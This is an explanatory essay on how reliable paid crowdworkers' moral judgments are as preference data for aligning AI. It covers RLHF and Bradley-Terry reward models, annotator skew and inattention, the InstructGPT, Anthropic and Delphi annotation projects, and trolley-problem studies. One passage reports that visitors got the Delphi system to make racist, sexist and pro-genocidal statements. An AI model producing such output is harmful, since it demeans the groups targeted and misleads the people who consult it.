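# How reliable crowdsourced moral judgments are as a signal for aligning AI

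## How a paid worker's moral judgment becomes training data

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting the next word across enormous collections of text. After this first stage, called pre-training, a model reproduces the abuse and bias in that text as fluently as everything else. Developers then pay people to mark which of the model's replies are more helpful, less harmful or more ethical, and train the model to write more of what people preferred. The best-known version of this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) calls the dominant technique for training models on human preferences.

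Some of the marking concerns facts or style, but much of it is moral, such as deciding whether a chatbot should help someone deceive a spouse, how it should answer a racist question, or when a warning turns into a sermon. Nobody has an answer key for such questions. The people who answer them are often workers a company recruits online and pays by the task or the hour. Social scientists recruit from the same workforce and have found that many workers already know the standard questions, some do not read carefully, and the group as a whole differs from the public. How reliable these workers' moral judgments are for training AI depends on how much damage each of those weaknesses does.

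### From one click to a trained model

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI dataset of contested requests, includes one from a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership and wants a legal way to avoid hiring them. Suppose a developer shows two replies to this request to an annotator, a person paid to judge model outputs or scenarios for a dataset. Reply A says that refusing to hire women is wrong and declines to help. Reply B explains in a neutral tone what discrimination law forbids and what the penalties are. The annotator clicks on A.

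Very little of this is recorded. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes a format in which each record holds a prompt, two responses, and a mark for the preferred one. Such records, called preference data, leave out the reason for the choice. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a user who feels tired and cannot concentrate. Three principles apply to the reply: be accurate, refer the user to an expert, and reduce the user's anxiety. Annotators who rank these differently will choose different replies, and the stored choice does not show which ranking produced it. The click on A could likewise come from a conviction about sexism, a guess at what the company wants, or a preference for short answers.

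If several annotators judge the same pair, the developer combines their choices, either by majority vote or by keeping the share who chose each reply. The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that learns from preference data to predict the score people would give an output. Developers need one because annotators cannot review every reply the main model might write.

The usual bridge from choices to scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each reply has a number, its reward r, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is a logistic function of the difference between the two rewards:

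P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A has a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1. Since e^−1 is about 0.37, the formula gives 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The prediction depends only on the difference, so rewards of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same result as 1.5 and 0.5.

The reward model is fitted by minimizing the total penalty over the stored choices, where the penalty for each choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to it. When the model gives A a probability of 73%, the penalty is 0.31 for a label of A and 1.31 for a label of B, so each B label reduces the difference between the two rewards more than each A label increases it. For a single pair, these effects balance when the predicted probability equals the share of annotators who chose A. If 73 of 100 annotators chose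 A, the difference stays at 1; if 90 did, it grows to about 2.2. If the developer had taken a majority vote first, both pairs would have been recorded as a win for A, and the data would not have distinguished the contested case from the near-unanimous one.

The formula also assumes that each reply to a given request has one quality, the same for every annotator, and that disagreement is random variation around it. This is a fair description of judgments about spelling, but for moral judgments it fits a crowd's combined view better than an individual's. Hitzig and colleagues scored replies by criteria that people in their study had written and rated. As the formula predicts, replies with similar scores nearly tied, and the higher-scoring reply won more often as the gap widened. Yet it won only a little over 60% of individual comparisons overall, while the scores agreed with the crowd's averaged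 ranking on about 75% of pairs.

In the last step, the main model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the main model towards higher scores while keeping it close to its starting point. One annotator's choice, even a mistaken one, can thus influence replies to requests that no annotator ever saw. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the main model directly on the same stored pairs, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other.

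### How online panels supply the workers

An online panel is a pool of people who take paid tasks or surveys over the internet. Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) is the panel with the longest research record. *Inside the Turk* (Paolacci and Chandler, 2014) reported that MTurk had more than 500,000 workers from 190 countries, most of them in the United States and India. Customers, called requesters, post tasks that typically take minutes and pay cents. Workers choose from a list that shows the newest tasks first. A requester can limit a task to workers with certain qualifications, such as a country of residence, a minimum approval rate on past work, or a tag the requester assigned after a previous study.

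After a worker submits a task, the requester approves or rejects it. A rejected worker loses the payment and has a lower approval rate, which can disqualify them from later tasks. Paolacci and Chandler credit this arrangement with keeping workers diligent, but also report signs that workers try to please requesters. This does little harm on a factual task, but on a moral one, a worker who suspects that the requester favours a certain answer has a financial reason to give it.

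Prolific, a British company, runs a panel designed for research. People sign up and fill in a profile, and researchers open a study to those whose profiles fit. Someone who takes part in a research study is called a participant, though the same person may also work as an annotator. AI developers recruit through such panels and through vendors that hire and manage annotators for them.

According to Paolacci and Chandler, the mix of workers who take a task depends partly on when it is posted, what it pays, how complex it is and whether workers discussed it on a forum. They therefore warn against assuming that two batches from one panel resemble each other.

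### Three distortions and two kinds of error

Workers are non-naive when they have already seen the same or a similar question and this may affect their answer. The standard moral example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person. Paolacci and Chandler found in their own records as requesters that about 10% of workers had done 41% of the tasks, and that more experienced workers were more familiar with such classic dilemmas. A worker answering a tenth trolley problem can repeat an old answer without making a new judgment. Familiarity can also change what people choose. In work that Paolacci and Chandler cite, workers' "intuitive" preference for cooperating with others declined with experience, then reappeared when the researchers measured it with a new task.

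Inattention means answering without reading or thinking enough for the answer to reflect a judgment. An annotator is inattentive if they skim the manager's request, miss the part about women, and mark Reply A down for lecturing a person with a question about employment law. In 2014, direct tests showed few differences in attentiveness between MTurk workers and other participants. Higher pay did not improve answers to subjective questions, and Paolacci and Chandler suggest that this is because a true answer takes no more effort than a false one. That explanation fits short attitude questions better than preference data, because comparing two long replies takes effort and clicking on one without comparing them takes none.

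The third distortion is demographic skew, which occurs when the people asked differ demographically from the population whose views the developer wants. Paolacci and Chandler describe MTurk workers as younger, more educated, less religious and more liberal than the general population, with Black and Hispanic people underrepresented among workers in the United States. Such a pool would probably rate a joke about the Virgin Mary as less offensive than the public would, even if every worker read the joke carefully and answered honestly.

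A larger sample reduces random error, which scatters answers in all directions and so averages out. It doesn't reduce directional error, which pushes answers one way, if the additional people come from the same pool. Suppose half the public would choose Reply A. A random sample of 100 people will typically miss that figure by about five percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 by half a point. If the developer instead draws on a pool in which 60% choose A, 10,000 answers will give a figure close to 60%, which is about ten points too high.

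A skewed sample biases the result in one direction wherever the missing people would have judged differently. Non-naivety does the same when experience moves people the same way. The effect of inattention depends on how the inattentive worker clicks. Random clicks favour neither reply, and in a large sample they will not overturn a majority, but they pull a lopsided result towards an even split. If 90% of attentive annotators choose A and one annotator in ten clicks at random, the total for A comes to 86%, and adding more annotators will not bring it back to 90%. Always clicking the left-hand reply has the same effect if the software shuffles the order, but systematically favours one reply if it does not.

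### What the annotator is there to do

All this presupposes some idea of a correct label, which developers seldom state. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the first, extension, annotators apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, so they should answer as the designers would. In the second, annotators supply evidence that the designers lack. This may be about a fact, such as whether a stated drug dose is right, or about a community's views, such as whether people find a word offensive. In the third, annotators have authority, like a small legislature. Their decision gives the designers a reason to comply because of whom the annotators represent, whether or not it is correct by some outside standard.

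Suppose that nine of ten annotators judging replies to the manager's request choose Reply A, which raises a moral objection, and one chooses the neutral Reply B. Under extension, the dissenting label is an error if the designers' policy calls for an objection. The designers can overrule it, and they can drop an annotator who keeps departing from the policy. Under authority, the dissenting label is a vote. It loses if majority rule decides, but deleting it would misreport what the representatives decided. When the annotators serve as evidence of community opinion, the label also counts, because it shows that one person in ten in this small sample prefers the neutral reply.

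Such a dissenter need not be careless or odd. Participants in *CoVal* rated criteria for this same request on a scale from −10 to 10, and on average they rated both stating a clear moral objection and keeping a neutral, non-judgmental tone positively. When Hitzig and colleagues reduced the criteria to four compatible ones, they left out both.

The roles also call for different quality controls. A gold question is an item whose correct label the designers have fixed beforehand, which they use to grade annotators. Inter-annotator agreement measures how often different annotators give the same item the same label. Coyne works out where each belongs:

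| Role | Whom to hire | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People likely to judge as the designers would | Gold questions, agreement | Usually a single verdict |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement | Usually a single verdict |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither | The share choosing each answer |
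| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither | Majority rule is the default, but the choice needs a moral argument |

Attention checks are an exception to "neither". These are questions with an obvious or instructed answer, used to detect people who are not reading. They ask for no moral opinion, and they remain useful in every row because a click made without reading does not extend anyone's judgment or represent anyone.

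How much the other two distortions matter depends on the role the judgments play. Under extension, Coyne argues, complaints that a pool is unrepresentative are misplaced, because the designers want annotators who resemble them. Familiarity with the questions may even help, as practice helps a proofreader. Under authority, or when the target is public opinion, skew is the central fault, and someone who has already judged fifty moral dilemmas may not represent well people who have never seen one. For evidence about harm, Coyne puts variety ahead of exact proportions, because people in a particular situation may be the only ones who notice how an output would hurt them.

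Coyne would choose the annotators' role separately for each question. They can apply the designers' taste when judging a chatbot's tone of voice, but they should provide evidence of community standards when judging offensiveness, and they need authority to decide whether the chatbot should take a stand on a political controversy. Authority is the hardest of these to establish. Coyne holds that annotators have it only if they form a random or representative sample and the designers have agreed to let them decide. MTurk workers, however, choose their own tasks, and requesters can discard their submissions. To the objection that people who answer to the designers can never have authority over them, Coyne replies that governments sometimes create agencies that make decisions independently of them or even supervise them. This shows that such an arrangement is possible, but a company that can remove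 annotators who disagree with it has not created one. If that company presents its model's values as the public's choice, it shifts responsibility onto people who never had control.

Instructions rarely specify which moral standard annotators should use. If annotators are told only to prefer the less harmful reply, some will apply what they take to be company policy, others their own conscience, and others their idea of what most people think. Coyne suspects that this mixture explains part of the low agreement researchers often report.

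### Where human judgments enter in 2026

Developers no longer depend on annotators for every comparison. In AI feedback, a language model ranks the replies instead. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced, is a form of AI feedback in which the model ranks replies by written principles. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 describes at length the values it wants its Claude models to have, and Claude uses it to produce training material, including rankings of possible responses. As recently as Claude 4, released in 2025, the vast majority of Anthropic's alignment training still consisted of standard RLHF data from chats, according to the company's *Teaching Claude why*. Anthropic has since added documents about the constitution, examples of careful ethical advice, and a wider range of training situations.

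People are still part of the process. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, the company engages workers through data-work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning, without saying whether people or models expressed the preferences. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and a July summary of Gemini's training content (Google, 2026) both explicitly list human-preference data among the post-training material. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is less specific, describing data that the company and its vendors create, some of it with experienced professionals, and data that its own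 models generate.

Human judgments also reach models through written rules. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 participants in 19 countries ranked four replies to each of several value-laden prompts. The researchers compared these rankings with those of a model that applied the Model Spec, OpenAI's document of values and rules for its models, first issued in 2024 and revised since. Participants agreed with the ranking model about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals for changing the Model Spec and set others aside. The ranking model had already learned from human preference data, and OpenAI acknowledges that this probably influenced how it applied the rules.

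## Who labelled the data in three published projects

Three projects from 2021 and 2022 published enough about their annotators to show where the moral judgments came from. OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own set of judgments to train an assistant. The Allen Institute for AI used its set to train Delphi, which gave a moral verdict on any situation a user typed in. All three models are obsolete, but anyone who collects moral labels today still has to decide whom to ask and how to handle disagreement between annotators.

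### InstructGPT and the researchers' standard

InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained further to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label the data, using Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies annotators. After training on this team's work, an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) gave replies that annotators preferred to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

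OpenAI chose the team with a screening test. The researchers labelled a set of texts as sensitive or not, counting anything that might provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political content, and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. They also compared each candidate's rankings of model replies with their own, and graded the candidate's answers to delicate prompts on a scale from 1 to 7. As a rough cutoff, candidates needed 75% agreement on the sensitivity labels and the rankings, and a score of 6 for their answers. Finally, the researchers asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech for. The researchers wanted a team that could cover many groups, and say they could not legally hire by demographic criteria.

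On a moral question, a test like this selects for candidates' outlook as well as their care. A candidate who isn't bothered by a crude political joke, or who is offended by mild criticism of a religion, loses points without having misread anything. If the labels are meant to reflect the public's view, this skews them toward the outlook the test selects for.

It is hard to tell how large this effect was. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them, to see whether its results held beyond the team that labelled the training data. This group favoured InstructGPT's replies about as often as the screened team did. Its members also agreed with one another more often, 77.3% of the time against 72.6% for the screened team, so the screening does not seem to have produced an unusually like-minded team. But these averages mostly reflect ordinary writing tasks. Annotators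 marked 6.9% of the prompts for training the reward model as containing sensitive content and only 1.1% as asking for a moral judgment, so even a strong effect on moral questions would barely change the averages.

To save money, OpenAI had a single annotator judge most comparisons, so the data doesn't record most disagreement between annotators. For each prompt, an annotator ranked between four and nine replies. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, all of which reflect one person's view. Annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a second annotator would have contradicted more than a quarter of the stored labels.

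OpenAI also settled some moral questions in advance through its instructions. It told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, and to do the reverse in the final evaluation. The same person could therefore reward a well-written cruel message during training and mark it down during evaluation, while following the instructions both times. OpenAI first asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but annotators had to guess how someone would use the text, so it switched to narrower questions, such as whether an output denigrated a protected class. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged on simple questions partly because OpenAI told annotators to reward replies that admit uncertainty.

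Coyne classes this design as extension, in which annotators apply the designers' judgment to new cases, and cites OpenAI's statement that "we are aligning to our preferences". The screening question about cultural groups fits less well, because it uses annotators' answers as evidence of what offends other people. But a 75% agreement test is a sensible way to hire annotators for extension. Ouyang and colleagues don't describe the result as humanity's values, which would be misleading. They acknowledge that the annotators did not represent the people who would use the models, and suggest giving more weight to members of a minority when a text affects that minority most.

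OpenAI's 2026 summary of the training data for GPT-6 Astra gives too little information to work out how many people judge moral questions, where they live, how OpenAI screened them or how often they agree. The company published all of this for InstructGPT.

### Anthropic's helpful and harmless data

Anthropic, by contrast, largely let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Annotators chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to make the model misbehave and picked the more harmful reply, so the developers knew which one to discourage. The dataset contained about 162,000 comparisons, including about 44,000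 from the harmlessness task.

Anthropic's researchers began with MTurk workers in the United States who held Amazon's "Masters" qualification. Roughly 20 of these workers had supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers assessed them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and kept working with those they liked. With additions from Upwork, this "select" group grew to about 30. A larger general group of MTurk workers did mainly harmlessness tasks. The researchers also tried workers from other countries, but informal spot checks suggested that their data was worse. Anthropic restricted the pool to improve quality, but this also limited whose moral views the data could contain.

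Apart from banning a few people for very poor work, Anthropic did not filter annotators by their labels. It assumed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and hoped that a varied crowd would make up for light checking. The researchers also had annotators rate one another's conversations, but agreement between writer and rater was a poor guide to quality, partly because annotators who often raised difficult topics received lower agreement scores.

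When the researchers labelled about 320 pairs themselves, they matched the annotators' choices about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor, though they suspect the sample was unfavourable. Some of the disagreement looks like inattention, since annotators often chose replies containing broken web addresses even though Anthropic's detailed instructions warned them about invented links. Some of it was probably random error. The largest reward model, which Anthropic trained to predict annotators' choices, matched the researchers' labels slightly more often than the annotators did. Training may have averaged out some of the noise, but an earlier round of preference training, before training on these annotators' choices, may also have helped.

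Anthropic's annotators could indicate how strongly they preferred a reply. The researchers also discarded every comparison with the weakest rating and gave the rest equal weight, so any close moral call that stayed in the data counted as much as an obvious one.

Coyne reads this project as treating annotators' judgments as evidence, because Anthropic selected people for the quality of their thinking and let them set the standard. Coyne finds it inconsistent that Anthropic also discussed difficult cases with the select group in a daily chat channel, because this mixed the researchers' judgments into evidence that was supposed to be independent of them.

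### When twenty people supply most of the labels

Anthropic and OpenAI both surveyed their annotators. The figures below are shares of those who responded. Only 19 of OpenAI's annotators responded, about half the team.

| | InstructGPT (19) | Anthropic, general group (115) | Anthropic, select group (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 32% | 82% | 68% |
| Black | 11% | 9% | 4% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 16% | 1% | 4% |
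| Asian | 53% Southeast Asian, 5% East Asian | 3% | 11% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 46% |
| 55 or older | 5% | 16% | 0% |
| University degree | 89% | 64% | 71% |

Two "human feedback" datasets came from very different people. The most common nationalities in OpenAI's survey of its labellers were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Neither company's published results cover religion or politics, which probably affect moral judgment more directly than age does.

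These are percentages of people, but a reward model learns from labels. If 20 people supply 80% of the labels, each supplies 4% on average. Suppose the 115 people in Anthropic's general group supplied the remaining fifth equally. Each would then account for about 0.17% of the data, and one prolific annotator would have as much influence as 23 of them. The ten Black respondents in the general group would together supply about 1.7% of the labels, less than half of one prolific annotator's share. If that annotator disliked moral warnings, that dislike would influence the model more than any preference the ten respondents shared.

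A standard measure of such concentration is the effective number of contributors, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. A hundred people with equal shares count as 100. The 135 people in the illustration count as about 31, or fewer if the top 20 contributed unequally. Suppose half of the pool from which Anthropic recruited likes replies that lecture the user and half dislikes them. A random sample of 31 people would typically miss the even split by about nine percentage points, while 162,000 different people making one comparison each would typically miss it by about a tenth of a point. More comparisons from the same 20 people would not reduce this error, so their personal leanings behave like directional error even though chance brought them to the task.

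Labelling of moral questions may have been less concentrated than this, because Anthropic gave the general group mainly harmlessness tasks. Some evidence also suggests that annotators' individual habits do not dominate what a reward model learns. Ouyang and colleagues divided InstructGPT's annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by the annotators they had learned from and 69.6% of choices by the others. That difference is small, but all five groups came from the same vendors and few of the prompts raised moral questions, so the experiment does not show how well the models would have predicted the moral judgments of people unlike these annotators.

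Outsiders cannot check this for Anthropic's data by comparing labels from different groups, because the company's survey was anonymous and nobody can link a respondent's answers to their labels.

### What an audit of the Anthropic data found

Anthropic released its data, and other researchers have used it widely. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) re-examined a sample and sorted the unreliable labels by cause. Some were plain mistakes. In one conversation, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked what other activities the assistant would recommend. The annotator chose a reply that kept talking about board games over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together.

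Most of the disagreement had other causes. Among pairs with low agreement, Yeh and colleagues attributed 28% to subjective questions, such as travel recommendations for a user the annotator knew nothing about. They attributed another 29% to different criteria, as when one person wants a direct answer and another wants the assistant to ask a question first. The largest share, 37%, came from people who noticed the same fault but disagreed about how serious it was. Together these causes account for 94% of the low-agreement pairs, which leaves few that carelessness could explain. A developer who deleted every contested label from this sample would therefore mostly be deleting differences of opinion.

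In pairs where both replies were bad, the audit found that the main causes of unreliable labels were harmful suggestions in both replies (39%) and false or irrelevant content in both (36%). Some replies explained how to kill birds or cheat in exams. In the helpfulness task, Anthropic's detailed instructions told annotators to express only a weak preference when both replies had serious problems, and the researchers then dropped the weakest preferences. Yeh and colleagues therefore somewhat overstate the problem when they argue that annotators had to choose at random because Anthropic offered no "both are bad" button. But the harmlessness task was bound to produce pairs of bad replies, since annotators spent the whole conversation pushing the model towards harm. The data then records the less bad of two harmful replies as the preferred one, just as it would a good reply.

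The audit was qualitative and covered only part of the dataset, so it does not establish what share of all the labels are unreliable.

Anthropic's 2026 disclosures still mention workers who select preferred replies, but they don't specify whether 20 people supply most of the comparisons, as in 2022. For Claude Opus 5, they don't specify whether the preferences came from people.

### Delphi and the step from description to verdict

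Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) introduced Delphi, a system designed to predict moral judgments directly, in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* A user described a situation in a few words, and Delphi answered with a short verdict. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, that killing one to save a child was acceptable, and that killing one to please a child was wrong. The researchers trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments that they called a moral textbook for machines.

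They assembled the Norm Bank from five existing datasets, which Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, list in a critique of the project:

| Dataset | What annotators did |
|---|---|
| ETHICS | Labelled clear-cut scenarios as ethical or unethical under a stated school of thought |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Judged whether social media posts were offensive, whether the writer meant to offend, and whom the post targeted |
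| Scruples | Chose the less ethical of two actions |
| Social Chemistry 101 | Supplied rules of thumb about everyday conduct and judged the actions they covered |
| Moral Stories | Wrote short stories containing a moral and an immoral action |

The five datasets are not independent samples of moral opinion. Scruples, Social Chemistry 101 and Moral Stories all draw wholly or largely on "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Moral Stories also takes material from Social Chemistry 101. All five datasets relied on MTurk workers. Where the datasets came with demographic information, Talat and colleagues found that the annotators were overwhelmingly white and lived in the United States.

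The Social Chemistry 101 dataset contains 292,000 rules of thumb, most of which were labelled by only one annotator each, according to *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025). The dataset's creators collected the labels from US residents between November 2019 and May 2020. The public dataset does not include the annotators' demographics, so Galarnyk and colleagues obtained them from its creators.

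For 400 of the rules, the creators had each rule labelled by 50 annotators from a group of 100. Annotators estimated, among other things, what share of people would agree with the rule, choosing from five options that ranged from under 1% to over 90%. Galarnyk and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistent these answers were, and got −0.032, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With an alpha this low, one annotator's answer is almost no help in telling which rules are more widely accepted than others, and most of the dataset has only one annotator's answer per rule. The result doesn't prove that annotators were guessing, because alpha can also be near zero when most answers match, if people give the same answer to nearly every rule.

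Disagreement also went unrecorded when the Delphi team checked the system's output. According to Talat and colleagues, three MTurk workers said whether a judgment the model had written was plausible, and the majority decided. This works well when nearly everyone agrees. If 90% of the pool would accept a judgment, a panel of three will accept it 97% of the time. If only 60% would, the panel will reject it 35% of the time, against the majority of the pool, and the recorded verdict won't show how divided the pool was.

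On examples it had not seen, Delphi gave the same answer as the Norm Bank 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. This shows that Delphi had learned the pattern in the labels, but not that the labels were right or that many people would endorse them.

Of Coyne's three roles, providing evidence about a community's views best fits Delphi's annotators, especially when they estimated how many people would agree with a rule. That role calls for a representative sample and a report of the share of people who gave each answer. Delphi's designers had no representative sample, and the system gave a single verdict instead of those shares.

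Talat and colleagues object to this step. Jiang and colleagues described Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it recorded what people judge to be right without claiming that they are correct. Talat and colleagues argue that a collection of judgments is no longer just a description once a system uses it to answer new questions. A user who reads "It's wrong" is being told what not to do, rather than that most of the people asked disapprove. Talat and colleagues also point out that a good description of moral opinion should include conflicting judgments, whereas a system that has to give one answer must remove the conflict. Delphi's designers did so by treating the typical answer as the correct one.

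Talat and colleagues explain why averaging fails here by contrast with a famous example from 1907, in which the average of many people's guesses at an ox's weight came very close to the truth. Averaging worked because the ox's weight did not depend on anyone's guess. Moral questions have no such measurement to check the average against, and majorities have been badly wrong. Hostility to Roma people is the majority view in some parts of Europe today, and a model trained on those majorities' judgments could repeat it. Societies have corrected such views through argument, but nobody can argue with a crowd average and no individual is accountable for it, a result Talat and colleagues call "populism without democracy".

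The strength of this argument depends on how a system presents its answers. If Delphi's answer had been that 70 of 100 American MTurk workers disapproved of an action, it would mostly have avoided the charge of turning a description into a verdict, though the sample would still be skewed. The comparison with the ox also assumes that moral questions have no answer independent of opinion, which many philosophers dispute. But the objection holds without that assumption, because even if moral truths exist, averaging the judgments of a crowd that shares a prejudice will not reveal them.

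In a later revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues defend their approach by citing the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed building ethics from the bottom up, by looking for patterns in many people's considered judgments. Rawls later added top-down principles of justice that can overrule common opinion. On this account, Delphi supplies the bottom-up part of a larger method. Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and tried to make it less biased, and both steps bring in standards from outside the crowd. Their practical argument is that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, such as screening job applicants, and that systems with no moral training do worse.

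The appeal to Rawls justifies collecting the judgments but not presenting them as verdicts. In Rawls's method, people go back and forth between judgments and principles and revise both, whereas Delphi's users received an answer before anyone had done that work. The practical argument, that a chatbot that answers moral questions has to get its answers from somewhere, is stronger. Talat and colleagues would rather build safety into machines the way carmakers install seat belts, which protect people without any grasp of ethics. Chatbots differ from seat belts, though, because people ask them for advice. The journal version of the Delphi paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), opens by noting that millions of people already use chatbots to help them make decisions.

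The public reaction to Delphi showed how readily people take such output as a verdict. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that visitors to the website soon got Delphi to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements. It also approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children, but called $15 billion wasteful. Within days the institute added a disclaimer, which Talat and colleagues quote, that people should not use the output for advice. Soon afterwards it required users to accept terms.

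Other researchers nevertheless built on Delphi's judgments. Jiang and colleagues report that one group used the system to steer AI agents towards social norms in text-based games, and another used it to help detect unsafe dialogue. In the games, a single MTurk worker's opinion from 2020 could influence how an AI agent behaved.

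## The trolley problem put to experienced and inexperienced workers

Most of the people who take a research task on MTurk have done thousands of tasks before. In *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019) measured how unevenly the work is divided, using records from TurkPrime, a company that helps researchers run studies on MTurk. Workers with fewer than 1,000 completed tasks made up 72.4% of the pool and did 12.3% of the tasks. The most active 5.7%, fewer than 5,000 Americans in a typical year, did 42.2% of the tasks, about 44 times as many per worker as the less experienced group.

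The records cover research studies, so labelling work may divide differently. In Anthropic's 2022 data it was more concentrated still.

Robinson and colleagues mainly blame researchers, who commonly admit only workers with at least 100 completed tasks, which excludes about a third of the pool. Their own test suggests that this rule matters less than they think. When they opened a study to anyone, 97% of those who took it had done more than 100 tasks, and 63% had done at least 5,000. About 4,700 new American workers joined each month, so the panel does not lack inexperienced people. But active workers probably reach new tasks first, and a requester who wants newcomers has to reserve places for them.

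### Two studies, about a year apart

Robinson and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to two groups of workers to see whether experience changes their answers. The standard group met the usual requirements of more than 100 completed tasks and a 95% approval rating. The newcomers had completed fewer than 50 tasks. Each group had about 250 people in Study 1 and about 150 in Study 2.

Each participant read one of two trolley dilemmas, chosen at random. In the switch dilemma, the standard trolley problem, the participant was the driver and had to decide whether to turn. In the footbridge dilemma, the participant could save the five people by pushing a bystander into the trolley's path.

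| | Study 1, standard | Study 1, newcomers | Study 2, standard | Study 2, newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would turn the trolley | 74.0% | 92.2% | 74.0% | 83.3% |
| Would push the bystander | 25.6% | 18.7% | 25.7% | 21.9% |
| Gap between the dilemmas | 48.4 points | 73.5 points | 48.3 points | 61.4 points |
| Had seen the trolley problem before | 63.8% | 14.0% | 75.5% | 9.9% |

Both groups distinguished between turning and pushing, but the newcomers did so more sharply. In Study 1 their gap was 25 points wider than the standard group's, a statistically significant difference (p < .001). In Study 2 it was 13 points wider, which was not significant (p = .16). If experience made no difference, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six.

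Study 2 supports Study 1 only weakly, but doesn't contradict it. With about 75 people per dilemma in each group, its estimate of the difference had a margin of error of about 19 points either way, a range that includes both zero and 25. Combining the published percentages from both studies, with more weight on the larger one, gives a rough estimate of 21 points, with a margin of about 11. The standard group gave nearly identical answers in both studies. Among newcomers, 92% were willing to turn the trolley in Study 1 and 83% in Study 2, so most of the uncertainty is about what inexperienced people think.

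A developer who kept only majority verdicts would get the same labels from either group, in favor of turning the trolley and against pushing. Keeping the percentages would give different results for the switch dilemma. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the standard group's 74% support puts the score for turning the trolley about 1.0 above the score for not turning it, while the newcomers' 92% puts it about 2.5 above. A model trained on the newcomers' answers would therefore learn that the dilemma is nearly settled, while one trained on the standard group's answers would learn that it is contested.

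### Other differences between the groups

Robinson and colleagues could randomly assign dilemmas but not experience on MTurk, and the newcomers differed from the standard group in other ways that could affect moral judgment. In Study 1, 54% of the newcomers were Christian and 15% were atheists, compared with 38% and 27% of the standard group. Democrats made up 31% of the newcomers and 48% of the standard group. In Study 2, the religious difference was about as large, but the political difference was smaller.

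A stronger objection to killing among religious people would not explain why the newcomers were more willing to turn the trolley. But religious people might distinguish more sharply between killing someone as a means and killing someone as a side effect, which would widen the gap between willingness to turn the trolley and willingness to push the bystander, as the table shows. Robinson and colleagues report no analysis that adjusts for religion or politics.

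Random clicking by experienced workers could also narrow the gap, but their other answers rule out enough of it to explain the results. About 43% of the standard group would have had to click at random to bring 92% down to 74%. In Study 1, 81% of the standard group passed all four attention checks, about the same as the newcomers' 79%. The questionnaire included a personality test with pairs of opposite statements, such as being organized and being disorganized. About 12% of the standard group answered these too inconsistently to rule out random clicking, compared with 4% of the newcomers. Even if all of that 12% had clicked at random, a true figure of 92% would have fallen only to about 87%.

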